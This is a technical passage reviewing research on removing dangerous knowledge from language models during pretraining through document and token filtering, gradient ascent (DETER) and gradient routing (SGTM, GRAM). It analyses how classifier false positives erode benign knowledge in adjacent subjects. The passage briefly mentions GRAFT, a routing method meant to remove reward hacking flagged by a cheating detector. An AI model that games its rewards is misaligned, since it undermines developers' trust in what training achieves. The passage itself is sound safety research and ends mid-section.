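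Unflagged pages can easily make up for the basketball article but not for the transplant one, since a page that explains the same immune cells will probably contain the same keywords. Suppose the loss on a subject is proportional to $D^{-0.1}$, where $D$ is the amount of text about it and the exponent is invented for illustration. A filter that removes 7% of the text on every subject then raises the loss by 0.7% everywhere. If it removes 53% of the text on one subject, the loss on that subject rises by 7.8%, and if it removes 99%, by 58%. Damage to a small subject would barely change an average over all benign text, so a single false-positive rate is a poor guide to what a model will lose.

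### Labelling tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents also discards benign text that its false-positive rate doesn't include. Suppose the target domain is medicine, and a 1,000-token article on hydroponic farming has one 50-token sentence about salmonella. The filter must either keep the 50 medical tokens or discard the other 950.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. They wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep other subjects, the nearest of which was biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

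They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often describe in words. They selected 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases. This method is too slow for a full training set, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish biological viruses from computer viruses.

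There are two ways to use the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents in models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text. This is the most direct evidence that finer labels preserve benign knowledge.

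An ordinary model would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical loss of the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. On multiple-choice questions, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects. Document filtering produced similar scores on these benign questions but left more medical knowledge in the model.

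The document classifier scored higher than the token classifier on F1, the usual measure of accuracy, which combines precision and recall (0.941 against 0.894). But the scores measure different things. A document classifier gets full credit for flagging a medical article even if half of the article is benign, so the developer loses more benign text than its precision suggests. The same is true of routing methods that label whole documents, such as SGTM.

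In another experiment, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the token labels, from medical to benign and the reverse, and trained models on the results. Even a small increase in errors made the removal of medical knowledge much less effective, though each further increase had a smaller effect. The experiment provides little evidence about the cost of false positives, because the flips went in both directions and random errors are the least harmful kind for benign knowledge.

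A more relevant experiment used a lower classifier threshold, which caught nearly all medical text and a good deal of benign text. The rationale was that a large enough model can learn what it needs from the benign text that remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the balance between medical and benign loss improved with size, but more aggressive filters consistently worsened benign performance. The rationale is least convincing for subjects close to medicine, where a low threshold may leave very little text to learn from.

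Token filtering doesn't require token-level labels. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels worked only slightly less well as token filters. When Rathi and Radford trained a large token classifier on labels from a small, weak one, it did better than its teacher, whereas a large document classifier trained the same way did worse. A developer with mediocre labels may therefore get more out of a token classifier than a document classifier.

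### Training against flagged text

A false positive can do more harm if the developer trains the model against flagged text rather than only removing it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, do this with medical text. They rank the documents in a web corpus by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on that text. This is meant to make the medical knowledge harder to restore later. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore it as with filtering alone.

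The documents used for gradient ascent make up 5% of all tokens. Glarou and Jaggi chose this stricter cut for its precision, because the model trains against everything in the set. Their published precision and recall for the two cuts allow the same backward calculation as before, if the share of tokens approximates the share of documents.

| | Removed (top 20%) | Trained against (top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
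| Precision | 45% | 94% |
| Recall | 99% | 51% |
| Implied share of medical text in the corpus | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Implied false-positive rate | 12% | 0.3% |

The two estimates of the share of medical text nearly agree, so the approximation seems reasonable. Raising recall from 51% to 99% increased the false-positive rate about fortyfold. Roughly 11% of the corpus was benign text that the filter removed, and 0.3% was benign text that the model trained against.

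The next table shows the change in loss relative to a model trained on the full corpus. General loss is the loss on held-out web pages. Biology loss is the average loss per token on the correct answers to 454 school and college biology questions.

| Parameters | General, filtering | General, DETER | Biology, filtering | Biology, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
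| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

Filtering alone slightly improved the general loss, even though it removed so much benign text. But the held-out pages had passed the same filter, so the test largely lacked the wrongly flagged subjects, and the models had spent more of their training on the kind of text that remained. Glarou and Jaggi caution that the test pages may share the classifier's blind spots.

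Biology is more informative, because those questions come from outside the corpus. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.30 to 0.49. Some of this increase must come from removing benign biology pages that the classifier flagged, and some from removing medical pages that it flagged correctly but that also teach biology. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. Gradient ascent added another 0.52 in the smallest model and 0.15 in the largest. The 0.15 isn't fully comparable with the other figures, since Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression at that size.

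They also trained token-filtered models, whose biology loss rose by 0.61 to 1.01. This was a larger rise than with document filtering, but these models had also lost about twice as much medical knowledge. With both methods, biology loss rose roughly a quarter to a third as much as medical loss. That is weaker support for token filtering than Rathi and Radford found. The ratio is a crude measure, however, because removing the last part of a model's medical knowledge may damage its knowledge of biology more than removing the first.

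A model's general loss can hide severe damage to its performance on one subject. DETER's optimiser keeps separate running statistics of past gradients for ordinary training and for gradient ascent. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing these statistics raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6 instead of 0.57, which means the model could no longer predict such text at all. The general loss differed by only 0.01 between the two setups.

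Glarou and Jaggi point out that a false positive in the gradient-ascent set harms the model twice, because the model loses the text and is also trained against it. Limiting gradient ascent to the medical tokens in each document somewhat reduced the damage to biology, but also made the medical knowledge easier to restore. They did not systematically vary their classifier's quality, and they list sensitivity to false positives as an open question.

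## An experiment that varies the false-positive rate

The filtering results show what a model loses when it never trains on wrongly flagged text, but not what happens when that text trains parameters that the developer later deletes. To measure this, researchers need text with known labels, so they can flag a chosen share of the benign documents and train a separate model for each share. Shilov and colleagues did this in an appendix to their SGTM paper, with English as the benign data and Spanish as the target domain.

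### The same stories in two languages

They started from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories in English, and had the language model Claude 3 Haiku translate every story into Spanish. The English stories come to 466 million tokens and the Spanish ones to 718 million. The Spanish count is higher because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was trained mainly on English and breaks Spanish words into more pieces.

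The model has 64 million parameters in 12 blocks. SGTM reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block, about 1.8% of all parameters. Training goes through every story once, in 33,120 steps of 128 stories each.

The researchers trained models for many combinations of recall and false-positive rate. For each combination, they filled SGTM's three groups as follows:

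- Flagged data: a share of the Spanish stories equal to the recall, plus a share of the English stories equal to the false-positive rate.
- Unsorted data: the remaining stories in both languages.
- Confirmed-benign data: a tenth of the English stories, correctly labelled in every run.

The English shares in this description add up to more than 100%, so the researchers presumably set the clean tenth aside first and divided only the rest. The calculations below assume this.

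They also trained a filtered model for each combination, which skipped the flagged stories and went through all the others once. Their measure is the difference between the two losses:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{SGTM}}-\ell_{\text{filtering}}$$

They calculated it separately for each language. A positive value on English means that SGTM lost more benign knowledge than filtering did, while a positive value on Spanish means that SGTM removed more of the target domain.

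### The gap without any false flags

SGTM raises English loss somewhat even when the classifier flags no English. In the paper's main experiment, which used the same model and stories, Shilov and colleagues flagged no English and left 1% of the Spanish unlabelled. SGTM finished with about the same English loss that a filtered model with the same labels had reached after 80% of its training.

The filtered model trained on about 473 million tokens, nearly all of them English. SGTM therefore learned roughly as much English from the whole collection as the filtered model learned from its first 380 million tokens. The true shortfall is probably a little more than 20%, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still falling at the 80% mark, and a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss.

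This gap must come from the method itself rather than from missing text, because every English story updated the retained parameters. Possible causes include the weaker error signal on unsorted stories and the disturbance caused by ablation.

The much smaller penalty of 5% or 6% on general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment is relative to a model trained on all the articles. Filtering out the biology articles improved general knowledge by the equivalent of 10% more compute, so SGTM was about 14% behind the filtered model.

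The 80% figure is only a rough starting point for the appendix experiment, because the main experiment put a quarter of the English stories in the confirmed-benign group, while the appendix experiment put in a tenth. The gap could be wider in the appendix experiment because fewer stories train the retained parameters to work alone.

### What changed as the classifier got worse

Shilov and colleagues show the results in two heatmaps, one for each language, and describe the patterns without quoting individual values. SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering across most of the grid. The gap was widest for good classifiers, which catch nearly all the Spanish and flag little English, and narrowed as the classifier got worse.

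SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings where the classifier missed some of it. Its advantage was greatest at a recall between 40% and 80%, where the classifier misses between 144 million and 431 million Spanish tokens and the filtered model trains on all of them. Filtering matched SGTM only at perfect recall, when the filtered model trains on no Spanish.

Part of the higher Spanish loss could reflect a weaker model. For the run with 1% of the Spanish missed, the researchers checked this by comparing models at equal English loss, and SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss. They did not publish that check for the other settings. They also do not report repeated runs for the grid, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

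### Why a narrowing gap doesn't mean that false flags are cheap

False flags could still hurt SGTM while the gap narrows, because the filtered models lose the flagged stories too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher false-positive rate raises the English loss from 1.20 to 1.45 under filtering and from 1.30 to 1.50 under SGTM. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although SGTM's loss rises by 0.20. The heatmaps show only the gap, so we can't tell how much false flags hurt either method.

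The subtraction almost completely hides the loss caused when the classifier flags English stories by mistake. Apart from the embeddings, SGTM's retained parameters update on exactly the same stories as the filtered model, whatever the two error rates, so both methods miss the same wrongly flagged stories. The difference shows only how much SGTM adds to or removes from that loss. This helps a developer who already has a classifier choose between SGTM and filtering, but it does not show how much benign knowledge a better classifier would save.

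The next table shows how much English remains at a recall of 90%. The last column again assumes the invented rule that loss is proportional to $D^{-0.1}$, where $D$ is the amount of text.

| False-positive rate | Unflagged English tokens | Training steps, filtering | Training steps, SGTM | Illustrative rise in English loss from missing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 466 million | 18,200 | 33,100 | 0% |
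| 10% | 424 million | 16,700 | 33,100 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 256 million | 10,800 | 33,100 | 6.2% |
| 100% | 47 million | 3,300 | 33,100 | 26% |

Under this rule, randomly flagging a tenth of the English would hardly matter, but flagging all of it would do serious damage under both methods. The heatmaps would not show this damage.

The filtered runs also get shorter as the classifier flags more text. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the filtered model trains for a third as many steps as SGTM. A developer with a fixed budget would probably use the spare steps to train on other text, as O'Brien and colleagues did and Shilov and colleagues did in their Wikipedia experiment. As the false-positive rate rises, SGTM might fall further behind a filtered model that trains on extra English in place of the flagged stories.

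Some of the narrowing is unrelated to false positives. If a classifier flags no stories in either language, filtering becomes ordinary training. SGTM then differs from filtering only in how it treats the clean tenth and in the final deletion, so the English gap should be small even if false flags are very harmful.

The embeddings may also narrow the gap, because flagged stories update them in this setup. The example configuration in the published code, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, likewise leaves the embeddings unmasked. The embedding table, which also turns the network's final signal into predictions, has 512 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. This is about 25.7 million parameters, or 40% of the model. An English story flagged by mistake still trains a large part of the released model, although many of those parameters belong to tokens that rarely occur in children's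 stories. SGTM's advantage from this grows with the false-positive rate, and it would disappear under the method's default settings.

### How the stories differ from a real training set

The researchers flagged English stories at random, which is the mildest kind of error. Simple stories share most of their words and grammar, so a model can learn from the unflagged stories nearly everything it would have learned from a flagged one. Real classifiers concentrate their mistakes on particular subjects, as the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues did on biology papers. Random flagging represents such mistakes poorly, and an average loss over all English stories would not show whether the model had lost its knowledge of one subject.

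The clean tenth makes the test milder still. It guarantees that the retained parameters train on 47 million English tokens with the removable ones switched off, even when the classifier flags all the other English stories. A developer whose classifier made that many mistakes would have no reliable way to pick out such a sample. The clean tenth also contains English stories of every kind, whereas a confirmed-benign group chosen by a real classifier would contain few documents that resemble the target domain, which are the ones most likely to be wrongly flagged.

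English and Spanish are also easier to separate than virology and medicine. Each Spanish story has the same plot as an English one, but the two differ in their words and much of their grammar, which matter most for predicting the next token. Removable parameters that have specialised in Spanish therefore help little with predicting English stories, so the error signal on benign text should weaken less here than it would with virology and medicine.

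The largest difference is how common the target domain is. Spanish makes up 61% of the tokens here. The table compares this with the previous section's two estimates for O'Brien and colleagues' target domain, each for a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

| Target domain as a share of all text | Precision | Benign tokens flagged for each target-domain token flagged |
|---|---|---|
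| 61% (the bilingual stories) | 94% | 0.06 |
| 3.6% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.9% | 8% | 12 |

The retained parameters miss about the same share of benign text in all three rows, but the training of the removable parameters differs. In the bilingual model, almost all the text that trains only the removable parameters is Spanish, so they should specialise in it. In the last row, they would train on twelve benign tokens for each dangerous one. Deleting them could then disturb the rest of the network more, and they might also contain the target domain less well.

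Although the experiment covers the full range of both error rates, it leaves out the case most likely in practice, where a classifier catches most of a rare subject but still flags mostly benign text. Even if a classifier with 90% recall flagged every English story outside the clean tenth, its precision would be about 61%. For precision to fall to 25%, the false-positive rate would have to be about five times the recall, which is worse than flagging stories at random.

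The Wikipedia experiment would suit such a test better, because biology makes up only 3.7% of its 3.7 billion tokens, or 137 million. Each percentage point of false positives would flag about 36 million benign tokens, so at a false-positive rate of about 4%, the flagged group would contain as much benign text as biology.

### Other experiments with label errors

No other published study seems to vary the false-positive rate while using gradient routing to remove knowledge from a language model. The closest experiments withhold correct labels instead. Cloud and colleagues did this with the forest stories and found that their method removed the target domain better than filtering when labels were scarce. It also raised the loss on other stories more than filtering did, which they call an "alignment tax". Missing labels can leave dangerous knowledge in the retained parameters, but unlike false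 positives, they cannot send benign knowledge into the removable ones.

The same applies to the test in which Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter GRAM model. They assigned labels by source, so every paper in the virology collection counted as virology, and hiding a label only moved text into the unsorted group. The compute ratio on benign text was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. That small gap doesn't show what would happen if ordinary web pages entered the virology module by mistake.

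*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reuses SGTM on Wikipedia to produce models in which biology is easier to separate from other subjects. The experiment keeps the original labels and division of the text, so any false positives come from Wikipedia's own classifier, at a rate the researchers did not set.

False alarms can also occur in GRAFT, the method for removing reward hacking, which uses a detector to flag cheating. If the detector flags an honest solution, only the removable adapter learns from it. The adapter's update is doubled, which *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* justifies as a way to keep the overall training pressure the same. The part of the model that the developer keeps would not learn from that solution, but another attempt at the same task may be an easy replacement, whereas a rare medical fact may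 appear in only a few documents.

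## Benign knowledge lost although it was never flagged

A model can also lose what it learned from benign text that the classifier correctly left unflagged. For example, the classifier may not flag an article on kidney disease, but the model may still predict such articles worse after the deletion. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with filtering on the same biology labels and tested the subjects closest to biology separately from the rest.

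### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The labels came from Wikipedia's classification service, which scores articles on 64 topics, such as chemistry, films and Central Africa. Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens.

This rule must produce some errors. An article on an antibiotic that scores slightly higher on biology than on medicine counts entirely as biology. An article about a botanist may count as biography even if half of it describes plants. Shilov and colleagues did not count the errors. As a rough guide, *Inferring the Topic(s) of Wikipedia Articles*, a project hosted by New York University's Center for Data Science, reports a precision of 83% and a recall of 58% for drafttopic, another Wikipedia topic model. If the biology labels had the same precision, about 24 million of the 137 million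 flagged tokens would be benign. That is less than 1% of the non-biology text, but much of it would probably come from subjects close to biology.

The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters in four ways:

- The baseline trained on all articles.
- The weak filter removed the biology articles.
- The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.
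- SGTM flagged the biology articles and divided the others at random, with 90% unsorted and 10% confirmed benign.

The researchers trained all the models for the same number of steps, then measured the loss on 5,000 held-out articles for each topic and averaged it over three training runs. Adjacent subjects are the three that only the strict filter removes. General knowledge covers culture, geography, history and society. The table shows the compute penalties.

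| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Adjacent subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

On biology, the figures of 95% and 99% mean that an ordinary model would need 5% of the baseline's compute to match the weak filter and 1% to match SGTM, a fivefold difference. The 99% figure is less certain because it lies outside the range used to fit the curve, where the smallest of the four models had about 1.8% of the baseline's compute.

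The negative values mean that the filtered models beat the baseline on general knowledge. The extra training on other articles, mentioned earlier, doesn't seem enough to explain this for the weak filter, because removing 3.7% of the tokens gives every other subject only about 3.8% more training, while the gain is equivalent to 10% more compute. A model that doesn't store biology may have more room for everything else, or the fitted curve may be slightly wrong beyond the largest model. Either way, differences of a few percentage points in this table may mean little.

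For SGTM's penalty on general knowledge, the calculations below use 5%. The paper's other figure, 6%, would change them by about one point.

### The same labels with different losses

SGTM and the weak filter use identical biology labels, so neither released model learns any medicine from the flagged articles. Yet the penalty on adjacent subjects was 38% for SGTM and 7% for the weak filter.

The 7% comes from removing the biology articles themselves. The model trained with the weak filter got slightly more training on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the baseline did, but it was still worse at them, because biology articles contain knowledge that helps with those subjects.

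Roland and colleagues found a similar effect with GRAM's dual-use subjects. Their models with 400 million parameters had a compute ratio of 0.92 on benign text when perfect labels were used to filter out all the target-domain text, compared with 0.99 when half the labels were missing. They suspect that the models also learned something useful for other subjects from the target-domain text. But that text was only 1% of the total, and their filtered models with 800 million parameters averaged 0.99 on benign text, so the true effect may be smaller.

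False flags could contribute to the other 31 points only indirectly, since both methods lose the same wrongly flagged articles. A medical article labelled as biology trains SGTM's removable parameters on medicine, and those parameters may then store more of what the model learns from unflagged medical articles.

Part of the gap isn't specific to adjacent subjects. The next table shows the penalties as the share of the baseline's compute that an ordinary model would need.

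| | General knowledge | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 110% | 93% |
| SGTM | 95% | 62% |
| SGTM as a share of the weak filter | 86% | 67% |

If SGTM's proportional shortfall on adjacent subjects had been only as large as on general knowledge, it would have reached about 80% of the baseline's compute on them, a penalty of 20%. Roughly 13 of the 31 points therefore look like a shortfall that SGTM causes on all benign text, and the other 18 look specific to subjects near biology. This division assumes that the general shortfall is proportionally the same for every subject, which nobody has tested.

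### Lost biology or lost medicine

Shilov and colleagues see SGTM's result on subjects adjacent to biology as a strength. Its loss on these subjects is between the losses with the two filters, and its loss on biology is higher than with either. They conclude that SGTM kept some of the medicine, chemistry and environmental science that the strict filter discarded, while learning less biology from those articles than the model trained with the weak filter.

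An article on malaria, labelled as medicine, might describe the parasite's life cycle and the drugs that treat the disease. With the weak filter, the whole model is trained on both. Under SGTM, the removable parameters have already specialised in biology, so they may learn about the life cycle while the retained parameters learn about the drugs. After the deletion, the model would predict the article worse because it lacks biology that the developer wanted to remove, so part of the 38% would be a sign of success. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect that a perfect filter, which also caught the biology inside other articles, would carry a penalty of more than 7% on adjacent subjects.

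The less favourable explanation is that the removable parameters also learned about drugs, in place of the retained ones. Features that help predict biology articles, such as Latin names, chemical word endings and the style of scientific prose, also help predict medical ones. The retained parameters would then get a weaker error signal on medicine, as in the toy model, and deleting the removable parameters would remove knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

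The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Measurement | If SGTM removed only biology | If it also removed other adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Where the loss rises in the malaria article | On the parasite's life cycle | On the drugs as well |
| SGTM's shortfall against the weak filter on articles with almost no biology, such as those on metal alloys | About 14%, as for general knowledge | More than 14% |
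| Adjacent penalty for a filter that removes biology sentence by sentence | About 28% | Closer to 7% |

The 28% is SGTM's penalty after adjusting for its general shortfall (1 − 0.62 / 0.86 = 0.28). Shilov and colleagues do not report any of these measurements, and they average the three adjacent subjects together.

Rathi and Radford came closer to the first measurement when they filtered medicine out of the training data and tested the model on biology. They used their token labels to remove medical passages from the biology test articles, so that lost medical knowledge would not count as lost biology. Removing biology passages from medical test articles in the same way would show how much of SGTM's penalty on adjacent knowledge comes from the biology in those articles.

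The published results rule out one simple explanation, that SGTM produces a weak-filter model that has trained less. Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training and found that, at any given loss on adjacent subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. The 2024 routing variant, and another that switches off the retained parameters while the network processes flagged text, did behave like slower versions of the weak filter. SGTM is therefore more selective than those variants, but it could still remove a good deal of medicine.

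The biology results give some reason to doubt that SGTM removed only biology. Its biology penalty was 99%, against 96% for the strict filter. If SGTM's one advantage were learning less biology from adjacent articles, it could not remove more biology than the strict filter, which never trained on those articles. However, the removable parameters may also have absorbed biology from general articles that the strict filter kept, such as biographies of naturalists, which would be consistent with SGTM having removed only biology.

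The other possibility is that deleting the removable parameters disrupts the network when it processes biological text, including medical text that resembles it. The confirmed-benign group contained no articles labelled as biology, so the retained parameters had little training in predicting such text without the removable ones. A fine-tuning test gives this explanation some support. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than that of a weak-filter model with the same general loss, although the two later converged. They infer that SGTM may have erased some biology only superficially.

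The losses on individual tokens are also hard to interpret. In the biology test articles, SGTM made many tokens moderately harder to predict, rather than making a few much harder. Shilov and colleagues take this as evidence that it removed biology broadly. However, biology articles consist largely of ordinary words, so some of the increase in loss may come from words that have little to do with biology. With GRAM, by contrast, Roland and colleagues found that removing a module raised loss mainly on a small set of words specific to that module's subject.

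The removable parameters can't have stored all the missing knowledge, because they were too few to store even the biology. Only 1.7% of the parameters could learn from the biology articles, and even before the deletion, SGTM had an 85% compute penalty on biology, meaning it had learned about as much as an ordinary model learns with 15% of the compute. The removable parameters are unlikely to have also held most of the model's medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But the retained layers may have come to rely on a few removable features for all these subjects, and losing those features could do more harm than their number suggests.

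### How far absorption reaches

This dispute depends on how widely absorption spreads beyond the flagged text. The mechanism that Cloud and colleagues proposed does not distinguish dangerous text that the classifier missed from benign text related to the flagged text.

In their clearest demonstration, from 2024, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on educational web pages. Each block in a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In layers 6 to 18, the researchers reserved the first number in that list for the word "California". Whenever "California" was the next token, they blocked the gradient through all the other numbers in those layers.

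After training, the researchers checked which tokens the model associated most closely with the reserved number by measuring the cosine similarity between each token's output vector and the reserved direction. The top three tokens were forms of "California". The next were Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which the researchers had routed. Changing the reserved number by a fixed amount while the model generated text also made it write about California.

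The 300 closest tokens show how gradually the association fades. They include:

- Californian places and people, such as Yosemite, Stanford and Schwarzenegger
- almonds and cannabis, both associated with the state
- distant places, such as Japan, Chile and Kerala
- words with no obvious connection, such as "parsed", "timeout" and "villain".

If California were the target domain, this experiment suggests that some adjacent knowledge, such as facts about Oregon, would sit in the part to be deleted, but it doesn't show how much. Cloud and colleagues ranked the tokens by similarity, and a token can be among the 300 closest even if its association is weak. Words used in similar contexts also tend to have similar output vectors in ordinary models, so Oregon might rank highly even if the model had learned most facts about it elsewhere. The researchers did not delete the reserved number and measure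 the loss on text about Oregon.

Their virology experiment, which routed only 20 tokens, did measure losses after deletion. After repairing the model, they briefly retrained it on two texts about hazardous biology to see how easily the knowledge would return. The loss on hazardous-biology text was still 0.182 above its original level. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation lowered this only to 0.171, so the deletion had affected the surrounding words almost as much. On general web text, the loss was only 0.032 above its original level.

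This shows that when a few words about a subject are routed to the removable parameters, the model can store other knowledge of that subject there too. It also suggests that, once the model has been repaired, its performance drops much less on benign text that is distant from the subject.

Roland and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether benign knowledge can depend on parameters that the developer later deletes. They varied how often a randomly chosen GRAM module took part in training on benign stories. All the labels were correct, so no benign story was flagged. They then deleted every module and measured the compute ratio on benign stories.

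| Share of benign batches with a module switched on | Compute ratio after deletion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 |
| 40% to 80% | About 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

Roland and colleagues attribute the sharp drop at 100% to the core network coming to depend on the modules. Correct labels did not prevent this harm, which came from letting removable parameters take part in benign training. In SGTM's Wikipedia run, 90% of the non-biology articles trained both parts of the network. The comparison is loose, because GRAM's modules were much larger relative to the network than SGTM's removable part, and this GRAM experiment used children's stories. Still, the result makes it seem likely that SGTM loses some benign knowledge that was never flagged.

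#### Which parameters unflagged text updates

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in the bilingual story model. They trained it with perfect labels, then gave it new stories in both languages with all masking switched off. For each story they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

separately for the removable and the retained parameters. Here $\theta$ is the group of parameters, and the ratio shows how large the story's gradient is relative to the size of that group. Without this correction, the retained parameters would dominate simply because there are far more of them.

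The relative gradient was larger for Spanish stories in the removable parameters and for English stories in the retained ones. The removable parameters also got much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. Unsorted benign text therefore mainly updates the retained parameters, at least when the benign and target text differ as much as English and Spanish do. Shilov and colleagues did not publish this measurement for medical articles in the Wikipedia model, where the removable parameters could receive a larger share of the gradient.

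Measuring gradient size also does not detect inoculation, in which the removable parameters already predict a sentence so well that every update is small. The retained parameters can then fail to learn the sentence even though they receive the larger share of the update. Detecting this would require comparing the model with one that had no removable parameters.

Gradient size is an unreliable measure of how much the retained parameters learned. In the same experiment, they got gradients of similar size from Spanish and English, only slightly stronger from English. But when 20% of the Spanish stories (about 144 million tokens) were unlabelled, the model after deletion knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, far less than gradient size alone would suggest. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their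 size. A large gradient from a benign English story therefore doesn't prove that the retained parameters learned the useful part of it.

### When the classifier flags every neighbouring article

The strict filter can be treated as a classifier whose false positives all fall on subjects close to the target domain. It flags every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and none on history or films. If the developer wants to remove only biology, these extra flags are false positives, except on biology articles mislabeled as another subject.

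Compared with the weak filter, the extra flags raised the penalty on adjacent, benign knowledge from 7% to 67%, but raised the biology penalty only from 95% to 96%. The penalty on general knowledge fell from −10% to −15%, which is an improvement, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would conclude that the stricter classifier had done no harm.

SGTM's loss lies 38% of the way from the weak filter's to the strict filter's, although SGTM flagged none of the articles labelled as adjacent. Adjusting for SGTM's shortfall on general knowledge reduces this to about a quarter. The retained parameters therefore learned a good deal from the adjacent articles, since otherwise SGTM should have done at least as badly as the strict filter. This doesn't mean that SGTM lost a quarter of the adjacent knowledge, because a model learns much more from the first articles on a subject than from later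 ones.

A real classifier would flag only some of the neighbouring articles. The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, flagged about half of the benign biology papers. With filtering, the penalty would probably fall between 7% and 67%. With SGTM it could be higher, because the wrongly flagged articles would also train the removable parameters on medicine and chemistry. Those parameters could then absorb more from the medical articles that the classifier did not flag.

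Shilov and colleagues did not train SGTM on the strict filter's labels, so the size of this additional harm is unknown. In a summary of their GRAM work, Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as a question for future research. Errors concentrated on neighbouring subjects are one example.

### Removing military topics

Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with "Military and warfare" as the target domain and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. As before, SGTM had a higher loss on military articles than either filter at any given loss on benign text, and it finished training with a higher benign loss than either filter.

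The repeat makes it less likely that the biology result depends on a peculiarity of scientific text, such as its vocabulary. It doesn't help explain the gap between 38% and 7%, because Shilov and colleagues plot the losses without converting them into compute penalties. The adjacent subjects are also much more mixed. Biographies of generals have a lot in common with military history, while those of singers have almost nothing in common with it. If absorption causes the loss of benign knowledge, that loss should be greater for the generals' biographies, but an average over all biographies would hide the difference.

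### From losses to exam questions

A compute penalty of 38% may correspond to only a modest change in prediction. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1 used earlier, SGTM's loss on adjacent subjects would be about 5% above the baseline's, compared with 0.7% for the weak filter and 12% for the strict one. It is unclear whether a 5% higher loss would make a model noticeably worse at answering medical questions. The missing knowledge might be many small details or a few important facts.

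Shilov and colleagues rely on loss because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford had the same problem with medical and biological questions, on which models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly for the effect of filtering to show. At 1.8 billion, they found a slight drop in biology scores, which matches the pattern in the Wikipedia losses, where the harm is greatest in neighbouring subjects. But this drop comes from filtering, which has no removable parameters to absorb anything, so it can't be used to predict how SGTM's additional losses would affect exam scores.

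The Wikipedia experiment may also understate the harm to adjacent subjects in practice. The researchers chose the confirmed-benign text at random, as in the bilingual experiment, so it included about a tenth of the medical articles, probably more than a real classifier would judge safely benign. But biology made up a larger share of the text than Shilov and colleagues expect of a real target domain, and a rarer subject might give the removable parameters less to specialise in.

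Evidence from larger models is no more specific. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with up to 5 billion parameters, and performance on benign text stayed close to that of filtered models at every size. Anthropic notes that these evaluations, too, measure next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks. The evaluations also combine web pages, code and scientific papers into a single benign score. Web pages make up 83% of the training text, so a loss confined to medicine would barely change that score.

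## Whether the retained parameters make up the loss

When a developer deletes the removable parameters, the retained ones may still supply some of the benign knowledge that goes with them. This can happen at three different times:

- Duplicate learning happens during training. If unflagged pages also explain that a fever after vaccination soon passes, the retained parameters can learn it from them.
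- Self-repair happens at the moment of deletion. Later parts of the network change their output when an earlier part disappears, without any further training.
- Relearning happens afterwards, when the developer or anyone else trains the model again.

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured their benign losses after deletion, so those figures already include the effects of duplicate learning and self-repair, and only relearning could reduce them further.

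### Learning the same thing twice

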